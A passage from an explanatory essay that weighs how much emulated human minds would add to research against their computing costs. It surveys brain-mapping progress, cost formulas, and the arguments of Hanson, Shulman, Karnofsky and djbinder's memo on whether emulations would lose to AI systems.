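# How much emulated human minds would add to research, given what they cost to run

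## What an emulated researcher would be, and how to count what one adds

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a person's brain into a computer model that works the same way. The model would take in sights and sounds through a virtual or robotic body, and it would think, remember and act as that person would. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a technical roadmap for it in 2008. Nobody has yet emulated a human or mouse brain. The technique is relevant to research because an emulation of a good scientist would be software, which people can copy. But each copy would need computers that a laboratory could use for other work.

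An emulation differs in kind from an AI system that has learned to sound like someone. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by running the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of physical detail. The report gives the example of a language model (a program that learns to continue text) trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the diarist's brain. An emulation would either recall the memory or recognize that it had none.

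Today's AI systems are simulations in this sense, to the extent that they resemble people at all. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes something closer to the border with emulation, a planned model of the human brain that would learn from data scientists intend to collect over five years. This "twin" would count as an emulation only if its inner workings matched the brain's, which good predictions alone would not establish.

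### A scan and a set of rules

An emulation needs a map of one brain's wiring, and it needs rules for how each neuron computes and how the connections change.

The map comes from a dead brain, which technicians fix chemically, set in resin and cut into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice, software traces every fibre across the slices, and people correct the places where the software has merged two neurons or split one. The result is a connectome, a complete list of which neurons connect to which, and how many times.

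A connectome will not run by itself. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper on whether a wiring map is enough to run a brain, lists what is missing: how strong the signal is at each contact, how the contact changes with learning, and what happens when a chemical such as octopamine washes through the system. Modellers have to supply all of that. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues, in Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley, did so for the fruit fly in about the simplest way possible. Each of their neurons follows what modellers call a leaky integrate-and-fire rule, which in its textbook form is

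τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R · I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting value, I the incoming current, R the resistance, and τ the time constant, which sets how fast the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The number of contacts between two cells sets the strength of their connection, and whether the connection excites or inhibits is a machine-learning guess from the images. Every neuron has the same threshold, time constant and resistance, because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

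This worked better than one might expect. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons sends activity through the network to MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The model also predicted which cells along the way would trigger the same movement if activated without any sugar. The team tested those predictions by activating the cells in living flies, and confirmed some but not others.

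For an emulated researcher, the rules for how connections between neurons change matter at least as much as the rules for how neurons fire. A brain learns through lasting changes in these connections, called plasticity. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on a scale from a network that never changes to one that grows and prunes its connections. An emulated chemist at the bottom of that scale might talk sensibly about chemistry but would not remember yesterday's results.

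The numbers in the rules ought to come from recordings of living brains, and the lack of adequate recordings is holding the field back. Anatomists can spend years on a dead brain, but a recording has to capture neurons while they fire, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with every spike resolved. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such coverage of a brain as large as a human's to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. Modellers would therefore have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, which they describe as an unsolved problem. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary from the same project, names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

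### How far the work had come by late 2026

Biologists have made much more progress in mapping how neurons connect than in working out the rules they follow. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have about ten complete wiring diagrams of it, the first from 1986. Models of the worm reproduce some basic behaviour, but the best recordings cover only about half of its neurons, for a few minutes, and under a third when the worm is free to crawl.

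In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in September a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The nerve cord matters because it links the brain to the body, and the female brain map behind Shiu's model did not include it.

In March, the San Francisco startup Eon Systems made a bolder claim, announcing that it had "uploaded" a fly and releasing a video of it walking, grooming and feeding. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the brain model was based on the Shiu group's published work, and only the link to a simulated body was new. Within days, the company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called the fly "still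 very much a work-in-progress". A critic asked in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* how the brain could steer the body without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and whether the model showed any known marker of working memory. M2now's *Flies In The Machine* points out that the model has no plasticity rules, so it cannot form long-term memories.

The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports an experimental reply from Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington. The team attached a network with a worm's wiring to the body of a virtual fly and trained the combination until the worm's connectome could drive the fly, even though worms have no legs. Training can evidently produce behaviour that viewers then credit to the wiring, so a lifelike video is weak evidence of an emulation.

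Only parts of the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, have been modelled. The largest dense map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts the biggest models of a column in that region at 50,000 neurons, while the Allen Institute puts them at 230,000. Both figures are well under one percent of the neurons in a mouse brain.

In the one notable run at human scale, researchers at Fudan University in 2024 simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Simulating about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, or 1/120 of natural speed. No human connectome exists, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections. The run was a test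 of the computers, and there is no reason to expect such a model to think.

Max Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report project, thinks an accurate emulation of a fly-sized brain could come in three to eight years and cost around $100 million. If that succeeds, he guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that both could easily cost ten times as much, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which puts the late end of the human range near 2100. Eon told reporters that it planned to emulate a mouse within two years. That plan is hard to reconcile with the current state of brain mapping, since the main American programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

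Schons's budget for the human emulation depends on prices falling. At today's equipment costs, his extrapolation puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion, even if software takes over nearly all the proofreading. His dates are also for generic emulations, not for copies of particular people. He expects modellers to have to pool data from many brains at first, and he treats copying one individual's memories and personality as a further, more speculative step. An emulated researcher, meaning here a model of someone who already knows organic chemistry or chip design, would require that step, because a generic emulation might still have to be educated.

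### Copies, speed, hours, and the computers they occupy

Suppose all of it works, and a computer now holds a chemist. She could supply more research than her original in three ways.

The simplest advantage is copying. A biological researcher takes about 25 years to raise and train. A second copy of the emulated chemist is ready as soon as the file loads, and it starts with everything she knows.

She could also think faster than a biological brain, because her speed would depend on the computers running her rather than on the speed of cells. A subjective hour is one hour of thinking as the emulation experiences it, and an emulation runs in real time if each subjective hour takes one hour on the clock. At 5× real time, she could work a forty-hour week in eight hours.

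An emulated researcher could also work longer. A biological researcher works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. An emulation has no commute and never retires, though it may well need sleep, since a faithful copy of a brain would get tired like one.

All three are expressed in researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is the research thinking that one biological researcher supplies in a year, or about 2,000 hours of it. Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. H100-equivalents make it possible to add up the capacity of different chips. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision typical of AI work.

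Five copies of the chemist, each running at 4× real time for 5,000 clock hours a year, would think for 5 × 4 × 5,000 = 100,000 subjective hours, which makes 50 researcher-equivalents. If running one copy in real time takes 1,000 H100-equivalents, and hardware needs rise in proportion to speed, the five copies occupy 20,000 H100-equivalents while they work, or 100 million processor-hours over the year. The 1,000 figure is only for easy arithmetic (Schons's estimate for a simple human model is 20,000 GPUs, and others differ from it enormously). Fifty copies keeping ordinary office hours in real time would use the same 100 million processor-hours. Under that scaling assumption, running copies faster or for longer hours doesn't reduce the processor-hours needed per subjective hour, though it may be worth doing for other reasons.

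What the emulations add to research is then:

**research added = copies × speed × hours × quality × value of one more researcher − value of what the same computers would otherwise have done**

Hours means clock hours worked in a year, divided by 2,000. Quality compares an hour of the emulation's thinking with an hour of an ordinary biological researcher's. A crude emulation would score below 1, but a good one could score above 1 because exceptional scientists can be chosen for scanning. The value of one more researcher is what an extra researcher-equivalent contributes in a year, as a fraction of the average contribution of existing researchers. This value usually falls as the number of researchers grows, so for a large group of copies it should be averaged over all of them.

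If quality is 0.9 and the value of one more researcher is 0.6, the fifty researcher-equivalents in the example contribute as much as 27 average researchers. If the 100 million processor-hours would otherwise have gone into experiments that contribute as much as 20 researchers, the emulations add the equivalent of 7. If the same processors could have run AI systems that contribute as much as 60, the laboratory loses the equivalent of 33 researchers by running emulations instead.

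The sum leaves out the one-time cost of the scan and the model. Thirty billion dollars spread over a million researcher-equivalents is $30,000 each, but the cost per researcher would be much higher if there were only a few.

Most of the disagreement about emulated researchers is about the term after the minus sign, which is the value of what their processors could otherwise be doing. The term is close to zero for biological researchers, who need a salary and a desk but take few processors away from other work. For emulations it is large enough to matter, and it has the least evidence behind it. Estimates of speed or quality can draw on what is known about chips and neurons, but this term requires a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do in the year emulations arrive, which on Schons's dates is at least two decades away. Two people can therefore agree on every figure before the minus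 sign and still disagree about whether emulations add anything. Someone who expects AI systems by then to do a scientist's work on a handful of processors will set the term so high that no number of copies can exceed it, while someone who expects AI to stall will set it at the value of some extra experiments.

If the price of computing halves, a laboratory can afford twice as many emulations, but also twice as many AI systems or experiments, so cheaper chips alone would not change which is the better use of its money. That would take something that helps one option more than the others, such as a brain model that needs much less computing, or work that people will not trust an AI system to do.

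## The view that emulated minds would multiply research

People who expect the most from emulated researchers usually assume a world in which nobody has built human-level AI. The economist Robin Hanson made this assumption explicit in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposed that designing a mind from scratch would be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt, while computers and brain science kept improving. Engineers could then port a brain to a computer the way programmers port old software to a new machine, knowing how each small part behaves but not how the whole thing thinks. In such a world no artificial scientist competes for the computers, so the value to subtract is only that of the experiments the computers could otherwise have run. The net gain then depends almost entirely on how good the copies are and how much they cost to run.

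### Train once, copy many times

An employer who trains a person gets one trained person, while an employer who trains an emulation gets as many as the computers will hold. The website of Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, has the short version: "Train an em to do some job and copy it a million times". ("Em" is his word for an emulation.)

Suppose training a chemist costs $500,000. Over a forty-year career of 80,000 hours, that comes to $6.25 per hour worked. Spread across 10,000 copies who each work 2,000 hours, it comes to two and a half cents. At that price, it would make sense to give the original a decade of extra study and a team of private tutors. But Hanson thought a mind might lose its ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, so its owners would want to save backups from before that point.

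He then asked what copying would do to wages. His example is an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if the copy would earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the money for her own computer and pay off the loan. The lawyer can agree repeatedly, and the copies compete with one another, so the wage falls towards the lowest that any one capable emulation will accept. By then a large share of all contract lawyers could be copies of her. Hanson expected a willingness to work for little to spread, because the emulations who have it make the most copies. Wages cannot fall below the rent on the computers plus the cost of whatever else an emulation needs in order to work.

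Research would then be limited by a shortage of processors instead of a shortage of talented people. If a good chemist earns $60 an hour and the hardware for a copy rents for $10, a laboratory with a fixed budget for chemists could employ six times as many, each as good as the best chemist who agreed to a scan. The fall in price depends on competition, though. Hanson noted that a family of copies might decide centrally how many of them to make, in order to keep their price up, much as a software company sells a program for far more than a copy costs. If only one good chemist has been scanned, her family could keep charging close to $60, but two rival chemists of similar ability would be enough to start the price falling.

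Hanson thought that emulations with only crude eyes and fingers could write novels or do mathematics, which suggests that theoretical research would benefit early. But his account fits contract law better than it fits most science. He conceded that copies of one person would think alike, which could be a disadvantage in trades that depend on creativity. He also pointed out that people learn most of a job by working alongside colleagues. Early emulations would have mostly biological colleagues, so running much faster than them might not justify the cost of the hardware.

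In a 2016 review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan granted Hanson the technology but still found that the reasoning in *The Age of Em* "simply isn't very rigorous". Hanson himself puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand, according to Andy Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. Hanson's argument about wages is stronger than his portrait of a whole society, because it depends on little more than free copying and competition.

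### Why a late arrival would be a sudden one

Hanson remarked in passing that delaying emulation would probably make its arrival more abrupt, because the supporting technology would have matured in the meantime. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) builds an argument about AI on a similar idea. It begins with a forecast by several AI researchers that exponential progress would soon make brain-scale computing cheap, and that human-level AI would follow within about two decades.

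Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), accepts that the hardware will probably come but questions whether the software must follow. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Neural networks have since made far better use of hardware than that record suggested. The argument survives this, because it works out what follows in either case:

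1. The more hardware an AI system has, the more it can do. Its owners can run it faster, make it more capable, or run more copies.
2. If hardware is the main obstacle, somebody will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest affordable machine can just about run it. There will be little computing left over for copies, and their number can grow only as fast as hardware does.
3. If software is the main obstacle, hardware goes on improving while researchers struggle. By the time the software works, computers are much better than one mind requires. Sandberg calls the surplus a hardware overhang, and it lets people run many copies, or very fast ones, almost at once.
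4. An early arrival should therefore be fairly gradual and a late one sharp. It is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

Sandberg described brain emulation as a way to avoid the sharp case, because hardware would probably be the main obstacle. But he added that if the neuroscience stalled, emulations would have an overhang too. As of 2026 that seems more likely, since modellers are much shorter of the recordings they need than of processors.

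How much emulations would add to research depends on when the software arrives, as a worked example shows. Suppose that battery research employs 4,000 biological researchers and that its funders set aside a fixed sum each year to rent computers for emulations. Running one mind in real time takes 1,000 H100-equivalents, the round figure used earlier. Each mind works 5,000 hours a year, as much as 2.5 biological researchers. The price of computing halves every two and a half years, so it falls by a factor of 16 in a decade. In 2050, the budget would pay for 1,600 minds. The example compares what happens if the same software arrives in 2040, 2050 or 2060.

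| Year the software arrives | Minds the budget can run | Researcher-equivalents added per year | Increase over the 4,000 biological researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 100 | 250 | about 6% |
| 2050 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 100% |
| 2060 | 25,600 | 64,000 | 1,600% |

The emulation is the same in every row. If the price of computing halved only every five years, the three budgets would pay for 400, 1,600 and 6,400 minds, so the effect would be weaker but still large.

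A late arrival of the software produces a bigger jump in research but less research in total. If the software arrives in 2040, the budget pays for more minds every year and also reaches 25,600 minds by 2060. By then the emulations have done about 230,000 researcher-years of work, which a later start never makes up. An early arrival is therefore better for research into things like batteries, and people who worry about sudden change have a reason to fear a late one.

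The table also makes the late case look too favorable, because it assumes that many new buyers would not raise the price of computing. Other people would already be renting the machines that make up the overhang, and emulations would have to outbid them.

A more awkward problem for the reasoning is Sandberg's explanation for slow software, that certain insights do not come faster when more people look for them. He doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 working for ten. If he is right, the 64,000 researcher-equivalents in the bottom row would have the same problem.

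Running emulations faster would partly solve this problem, though it would not speed up their experiments. A thousand emulations at 10× real time would each do ten years of thinking in one year and, on the earlier assumption about speed, would use no more processor-hours than ten thousand running in real time.

### Teams that share one origin

So far this section has treated each copy as just another worker. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asked what copies of one person could do together that strangers could not. Much of his answer depends on whether the copies would let someone delete them. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the aims they share.

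Operators who regularly save an emulation's state could start every short task with a fresh copy from its best moment. A mathematician who thinks brilliantly for only two hours a week could then work at that level on each task. When a copy finishes, the operators delete it and run the next one on the same computer. Shulman guessed that this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. For longer work, the operators could save a new state after the emulation has learned what the job requires. In the earlier sum, the method would raise quality without adding hardware. It suits checking a proof better than following a hunch for six months, because deleting a copy also deletes everything it learned and did not write down.

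Shulman expected more from cumulative improvement. Operators could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all, and use the best as the template for the next generation. They could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery. He thought most of these changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive.

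Copies of one person could also trust each other more easily than ordinary collaborators can. Researchers who work together must settle who gets credit and who can keep a secret, without being able to observe each other's motives. Copies start with the same motives, which their operators can test exhaustively through staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Experience would eventually make the copies diverge, so members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted before that happened. Such a group could keep its methods secret and limit its own numbers, so that competition did not drive its wages down to the rent. It could then spend the profits on further experiments.

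Shulman addresses whether anyone would agree to this by citing a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. He admits that the question leaves out copies who exist side by side. Agreeing to a thought experiment is also different from accepting one's own deletion. But the scheme would need only a few willing and capable volunteers, because their copies could outbid everyone else's for hardware.

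Shulman presents this as a danger at least as much as an opportunity. A government could staff its army and police with copies of one loyal person, regularly restore them to the same saved state, and make a tyranny permanent. A society that could routinely replace 90 percent of its members after losing them might also be more willing to start a war. Competition could push laboratories to alter emulations in ways that raise output but put their sanity or values at some risk. Shulman also sees one hopeful use: rival states could enforce treaties through joint inspection teams of copies that each side trusts.

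### Temporary copies who retire

Holden Karnofsky also describes temporary copies in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, but his are not deleted. His "digital people" include emulations and any other people who exist as software, and he assumes they are conscious and have human rights. After finishing a task, a copy could retire to a pleasant virtual life, run at very low speed to keep the cost low.

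How much retirement adds to the cost of a copy's work depends on the length of the job. Suppose that a retired copy runs at a thousandth of real time, that costs fall in proportion to speed, and that computing keeps halving in price every two and a half years. Her whole retirement, however long, then costs about as much as 32 hours of running in real time at the price on the day she stops work. That adds about 3 percent to the cost of a 1,000-hour job, but makes a job done by one of Shulman's one-hour copies 33 times as expensive. Laboratories that respect Karnofsky's assumption about rights would therefore use temporary copies for projects of some weeks or months, and would lose most of the gain from restarting a mind at its peak every hour.

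Karnofsky also suggests that a digital person could make hundreds of copies of herself to try different approaches to a problem, then make many copies of the most successful one. How well this works depends on whether attempts fail by chance or because of a limitation the copies share. Suppose a single copy has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem. If the attempts are independent, 200 copies have a 98 percent chance of at least one success. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that her way of thinking suits the problem, in which case each copy succeeds one time in five, and that otherwise no copy can succeed. A single copy's chance is still 2 percent, but the chance that at least one of 200 copies succeeds is only 10 percent. Hanson has this worry about copies who think alike, and a laboratory that shared it would scan many different people.

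The benefit most specific to emulation is in the social sciences. To study whether meditation helps people, researchers now have to compare groups who differ in many other ways. A digital person could make a copy who meditates for several years, perhaps at high speed, and then compare themselves with the copy. The emulations would be experimental subjects as well as researchers, so a count of researcher-equivalents would leave out this benefit. Such experiments would not help with battery chemistry, and, as Karnofsky says, they would need strict rules on consent.

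Emulated researchers, however fast, would be only as clever as the people they were copied from. David Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that with most other kinds of AI, programmers can usually improve the program, but making an already accurate emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. He concludes that emulation alone would not produce minds above the human level. It might still speed up their arrival, for instance if large groups of fast emulations worked on AI, if engineers learned to modify emulated brains, or if the models taught scientists how thinking works. All of these start with human-level minds doing a great deal of research, so Chalmers's argument implies a limit on how intelligent the first emulations would be, but not on what they might discover.

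### What has to be true

The case depends on cheap hardware for each mind. Hanson assumed in 1994 that a brain model would take 10¹⁵ instructions per second, or roughly one H100-equivalent. If each mind took 20,000 H100-equivalents instead, in line with Schons's estimate, the battery researchers' budget would run 80 minds in 2050 instead of 1,600, and would add 5 percent to their field instead of doubling it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is more optimistic about hardware in general. It gives a 30 percent chance that computers already match the brain at the cost of a human worker, a 45 percent chance that they will start to between now and 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it will happen later. But a machine can do as much useful computing as the brain and still be too small to run a model that tracks each of the brain's neurons.

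The view also depends on faithful copies being possible, which some philosophers and scientists listed by Chalmers deny. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that no machine can equal a human mind. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that Dreyfus and Penrose leave room for the brain to be another kind of mechanism, which engineers could build by other means. Artificial minds may therefore be possible in principle, but the case for more research depends on cheap copies running on ordinary processors, which his answer doesn't support. Hanson thought Penrose's idea, which involves quantum gravity, was extremely unlikely to be right.

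The practical doubts are stronger. A brain model can be nearly right and still be useless in a laboratory. Hanson himself expected early emulations to go mad if they got something like the hormonal control of emotion wrong. Eon's critics were asking for signs of working memory in a simulated fly.

Finally, the view depends on a lack of thinking being what holds research back. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the growth assumptions behind forecasts of rapidly self-improving AI. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper gives the example of computer chips, whose capacity doubled every 18 months. Nick Bostrom had attributed this to roughly constant design effort, but the effort kept increasing. If a field has to keep adding people just to maintain its pace, then doubling its researchers once adds less than it seems to. Thorstad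 is arguing against explosive growth, though, and a large one-time gain could still be possible if he is right. The chip example also partly supports the optimists, because progress continued for as long as the effort grew, and emulations would supply more effort each time computing became cheaper.

The whole case still depends on Hanson's opening assumption that human-level AI would be slow to arrive. In a talk about his book, he defended it by citing AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field. They typically told him that the field had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability in that time, which he took to mean it would need another two to four centuries. Progress since then has made that estimate look much too slow. Hanson had also written in 1994 that the era of uploads would end once human-level AI ran at a competitive hardware cost.

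## The view that emulations would come too late and lose to AI systems

Hanson assumed that nobody would build human-level AI before the first emulation. People who expect little from emulated researchers usually assume that AI will come first. The most detailed case for their view is djbinder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a long memo posted on 28 April 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The author's Effective Altruism Forum profile lists a physics doctorate and biosecurity work at Open Philanthropy, a research funder.

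The memo is about whether emulations could make the arrival of very capable AI safer, but most of its argument applies to research in general. It has four steps:

1. Human-level AI will probably arrive before anyone can emulate a human brain.
2. Even with very capable AI to help, the first human emulation would then take about a year or more, because much of the work involves tissue that nobody can hurry.
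3. Each emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents.
4. AI systems running on the same processors would do far more thinking, so an emulation would make sense only for a job that specifically needs a human.

The figures are rough, as djbinder repeatedly warns. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote most of the appendices that derive them, though djbinder claims all the ideas and edited the main text at length. Neither of the two comments on the post tested the figures. In one, a reader agreed that emulation is a poor investment, and in the other, djbinder replied about how to label writing done with AI.

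### Which would come first

On the first step, djbinder expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. That emulation would be of a generic brain, and on djbinder's reading it could not form lasting memories. Other forecasts for emulation are no earlier. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, a short explainer, gives Anders Sandberg's median date for emulation as 2064. According to LessWrong's reference page, *Whole Brain Emulation*, the 2008 roadmap concluded that emulation was possible before mid-century if technology kept improving and the work received enough funding.

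The memo goes too far in suggesting that everyone who has thought about the question agrees. The explainer more carefully says that opinions differ but researchers tend to expect AI first. Someone who expects human-level AI around 2050 can't rule out that emulation will come first. But emulation would have to arrive near the early end of Schons's range, and most large scientific projects finish later than their early estimates.

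More money could change whether emulations or AI systems come first, though probably not soon. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working on brain emulation worldwide. By djbinder's figures, a billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times what the field spends in a year, but a field that small would need years to hire and train people and build laboratories.

Some critics think that more brain research would also speed up AI. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problems in emulation would mostly help people build more capable AI, because it is easier to get useful abilities from brain science than a working emulation of a person. A commenter on the LessWrong version mostly agreed but defended mapping whole brains as a good project in itself. By contrast, djbinder estimates that $100 million of emulation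 research would speed up AI by only about a day, since neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. AI would stay ahead either way, with a larger lead if the critics are right and the same lead if djbinder is.

### The year or more after human-level AI

If a very capable AI arrived tomorrow and were asked to emulate a chemist's brain, it could trace neurons through the images, correct its own mistakes and plan the experiments. But the steps that involve tissue would remain, and most of them have to happen in order.

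The team would first experiment on neurons to find the rules of plasticity, by which the emulated chemist would learn, and djbinder allows 3 to 12 months for this. Technicians would grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a known way, fix them chemically and read their molecular state under a microscope. Fixing kills a cell, so each cell can be read at only one moment. A batch takes one to three months to mature. If the team can work out most of the rules by simulating the molecules on a computer, two batches might be enough, one to find the rules and one to check them, in 3 to 6 months. Otherwise the team would need three or four batches and 6 to 12 months.

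Nobody knows how many readings working out the rules would take. A million readings would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Biologists have not worked out the full rules for even one of the brain's 100 to 1,000 types of neuron.

The next step is to emulate a mouse, which would take 2 to 4 months. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that forgot to stain for an important molecule would find out only when the emulation behaved wrongly, and couldn't scan that brain again. It is better to make that mistake on a mouse than on a human. A mouse brain has 1/2,400 of the volume of a human one, and on the memo's figures a hundred microscopes could photograph it in under a month. The team would spend the rest of the time comparing the emulated mouse with real mice, and starting again if they differed. A cautious team might want to do the same with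 a monkey.

The human scan would take another 2 to 4 months. Technicians would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each and soak them in a gel that swells them at least sixteenfold in each direction, so that light microscopes can pick out single connections. Scanning a brain this way would take about 16,000 microscopes to finish in one year, and four times as many to finish in three months. Factories now make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year, so they would have to make tens of thousands while the earlier experiments ran.

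The appendix on this step gives the width of a one-millimetre block after sixteenfold swelling as 16 centimetres instead of 1.6. As a result, it puts the volume of gel in the laboratory at about 27 cubic metres, when it should be about 27 litres. The error doesn't affect the timetable, but it is a reason to treat the appendices as first drafts.

A more capable AI might not find a shortcut to scanning a brain, because the scan must capture details about 15 nanometres across throughout 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. Functional MRI works on living people, but even its finest brain scans are several thousand times too coarse.

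The three steps would take 7 to 20 months if done one after another. djbinder's own total is about six months if everything works the first time, presumably because some steps overlap, and easily more than twelve otherwise. Even this seems optimistic, because it assumes that an AI well beyond human level removes every delay that isn't physical, and it includes no time for checking the emulation once it runs. A laboratory would want to know whether the chemist stays sane and keeps learning over a year of work. That test would take ten weeks at 5× real time, which is about the fastest djbinder thinks possible.

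A delay of a year or two matters a lot for the memo's question, because the most important decisions about AI may have been made by then. For battery research, the delay alone would matter little. The bigger problem for emulated chemists is that anyone able to build them this way would already have an AI that could direct the project.

### What the same processors could do instead

djbinder makes three cost comparisons, using 20,000 H100-equivalents per emulation at $2 an hour each, or $40,000 for an hour on the clock.

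The most useful comparison for research is how many AI instances could run on the hardware needed for one emulation. A current frontier model needs 8 to 16 H100s per instance, so that hardware could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances. If the leading models of 2028 to 2030 need 100 processors per instance, the number falls to 200. These figures compare hardware, not research output, because a model instance is not equivalent to a researcher.

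Each instance would have to do little research for the two uses of the processors to come out equal. The table gives the required amount as a share of one biological researcher's output, hour for hour. The calculation assumes that the emulation thinks as well as its original and that the instances' contributions add together.

| Instances on the same processors | Share needed to match an emulation in real time | Share needed to match one at 5× real time |
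|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Even in the case that most favours the emulation, the AI instances match it if each does a fortieth of a researcher's work. The table may also favour the emulation too much, because one running copy of a model can usually answer many requests at once. But if the work needs one sustained line of thought that no instance can follow, 2,500 instances may contribute nothing.

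The second comparison is the price of a 2,000-word memo. An AI model writes it in about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. At April 2026 prices of $10 to $30 per million output tokens, that costs 3 to 9 cents. An emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, which djbinder estimates is roughly a million times as much.

This comparison is the least fair of the three. It assumes that the two memos are equally good, and it counts only the words in the finished memo, although the tokens a model uses to research and reason beforehand are also billed. A million tokens would cost $10 to $30. If the emulation needs four subjective hours, its memo costs $160,000 in real time or $32,000 at 5× real time, which is still 1,000 to 16,000 times as much. The exact price of a late-2026 model hardly matters, because even with a million tokens of preparation, tokens would have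 to cost about a thousand times the top of the April range before the emulation became cheaper.

An hour of the emulation's thinking costs $8,000 to $40,000, depending on its speed, which is 40 to 200 times the roughly $200 an hour that a senior professional costs. This is the fairest comparison of output, because both amounts pay for an hour of human thought. But it uses 2026 computing prices for a technology that does not exist yet. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as in the battery example, the emulation's cost falls to the professional's between about 2039 and 2045. An emulation that arrived in the late 2040s, in a world without human-level AI, could then be cheaper than the professional. One that followed an early AI in 2033 would still cost roughly 6 to 29 times as much.

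Cheaper computing would not change the comparison with AI, so the fourth step still holds even if the memo's prices soon go out of date.

### If governments halted AI development

A halt to AI development would help emulated researchers only if it also restricted the use of existing AI, or if it came while AI was still poor at science. Although djbinder thinks a halt is their best chance, a ban on developing better AI would not necessarily stop people from using the AI they already had. If the halt came after human-level AI, laboratories could keep running thousands of AI instances on the processors that one emulation needs.

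An early halt has a drawback of its own, because the timetable of about a year depends on help from very capable AI. The memo's simple model of a halt that might collapse in any month, with the same probability each time, makes it possible to see how much this matters. If the halt lasts L months on average and emulation takes T months to build, then

**chance that the halt outlasts the work = e^(−T/L)**

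If the halt lasts five years on average and the project takes one year, the chance of finishing before the halt ends is 82 percent. If the AI left running can't help much and the project takes twenty years, the chance is under 2 percent.

Emulations would do well in a middle case. Governments might halt AI development when AI is excellent at tracing neurons and planning cell experiments but still bad at science in general. This is possible because tracing is a narrow skill at which AI has improved quickly, but the halt would have to come at the right time and last for years.

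According to djbinder, spending money in advance would not help much. The neuron experiments are the bottleneck, and planning them requires near-human-level AI, so spending $100 million beforehand might bring the first emulation forward by about 0.3 months. If the project takes one year, that raises the chance of finishing before a halt collapses by at most 0.9 percentage points.

### If emulations became much cheaper

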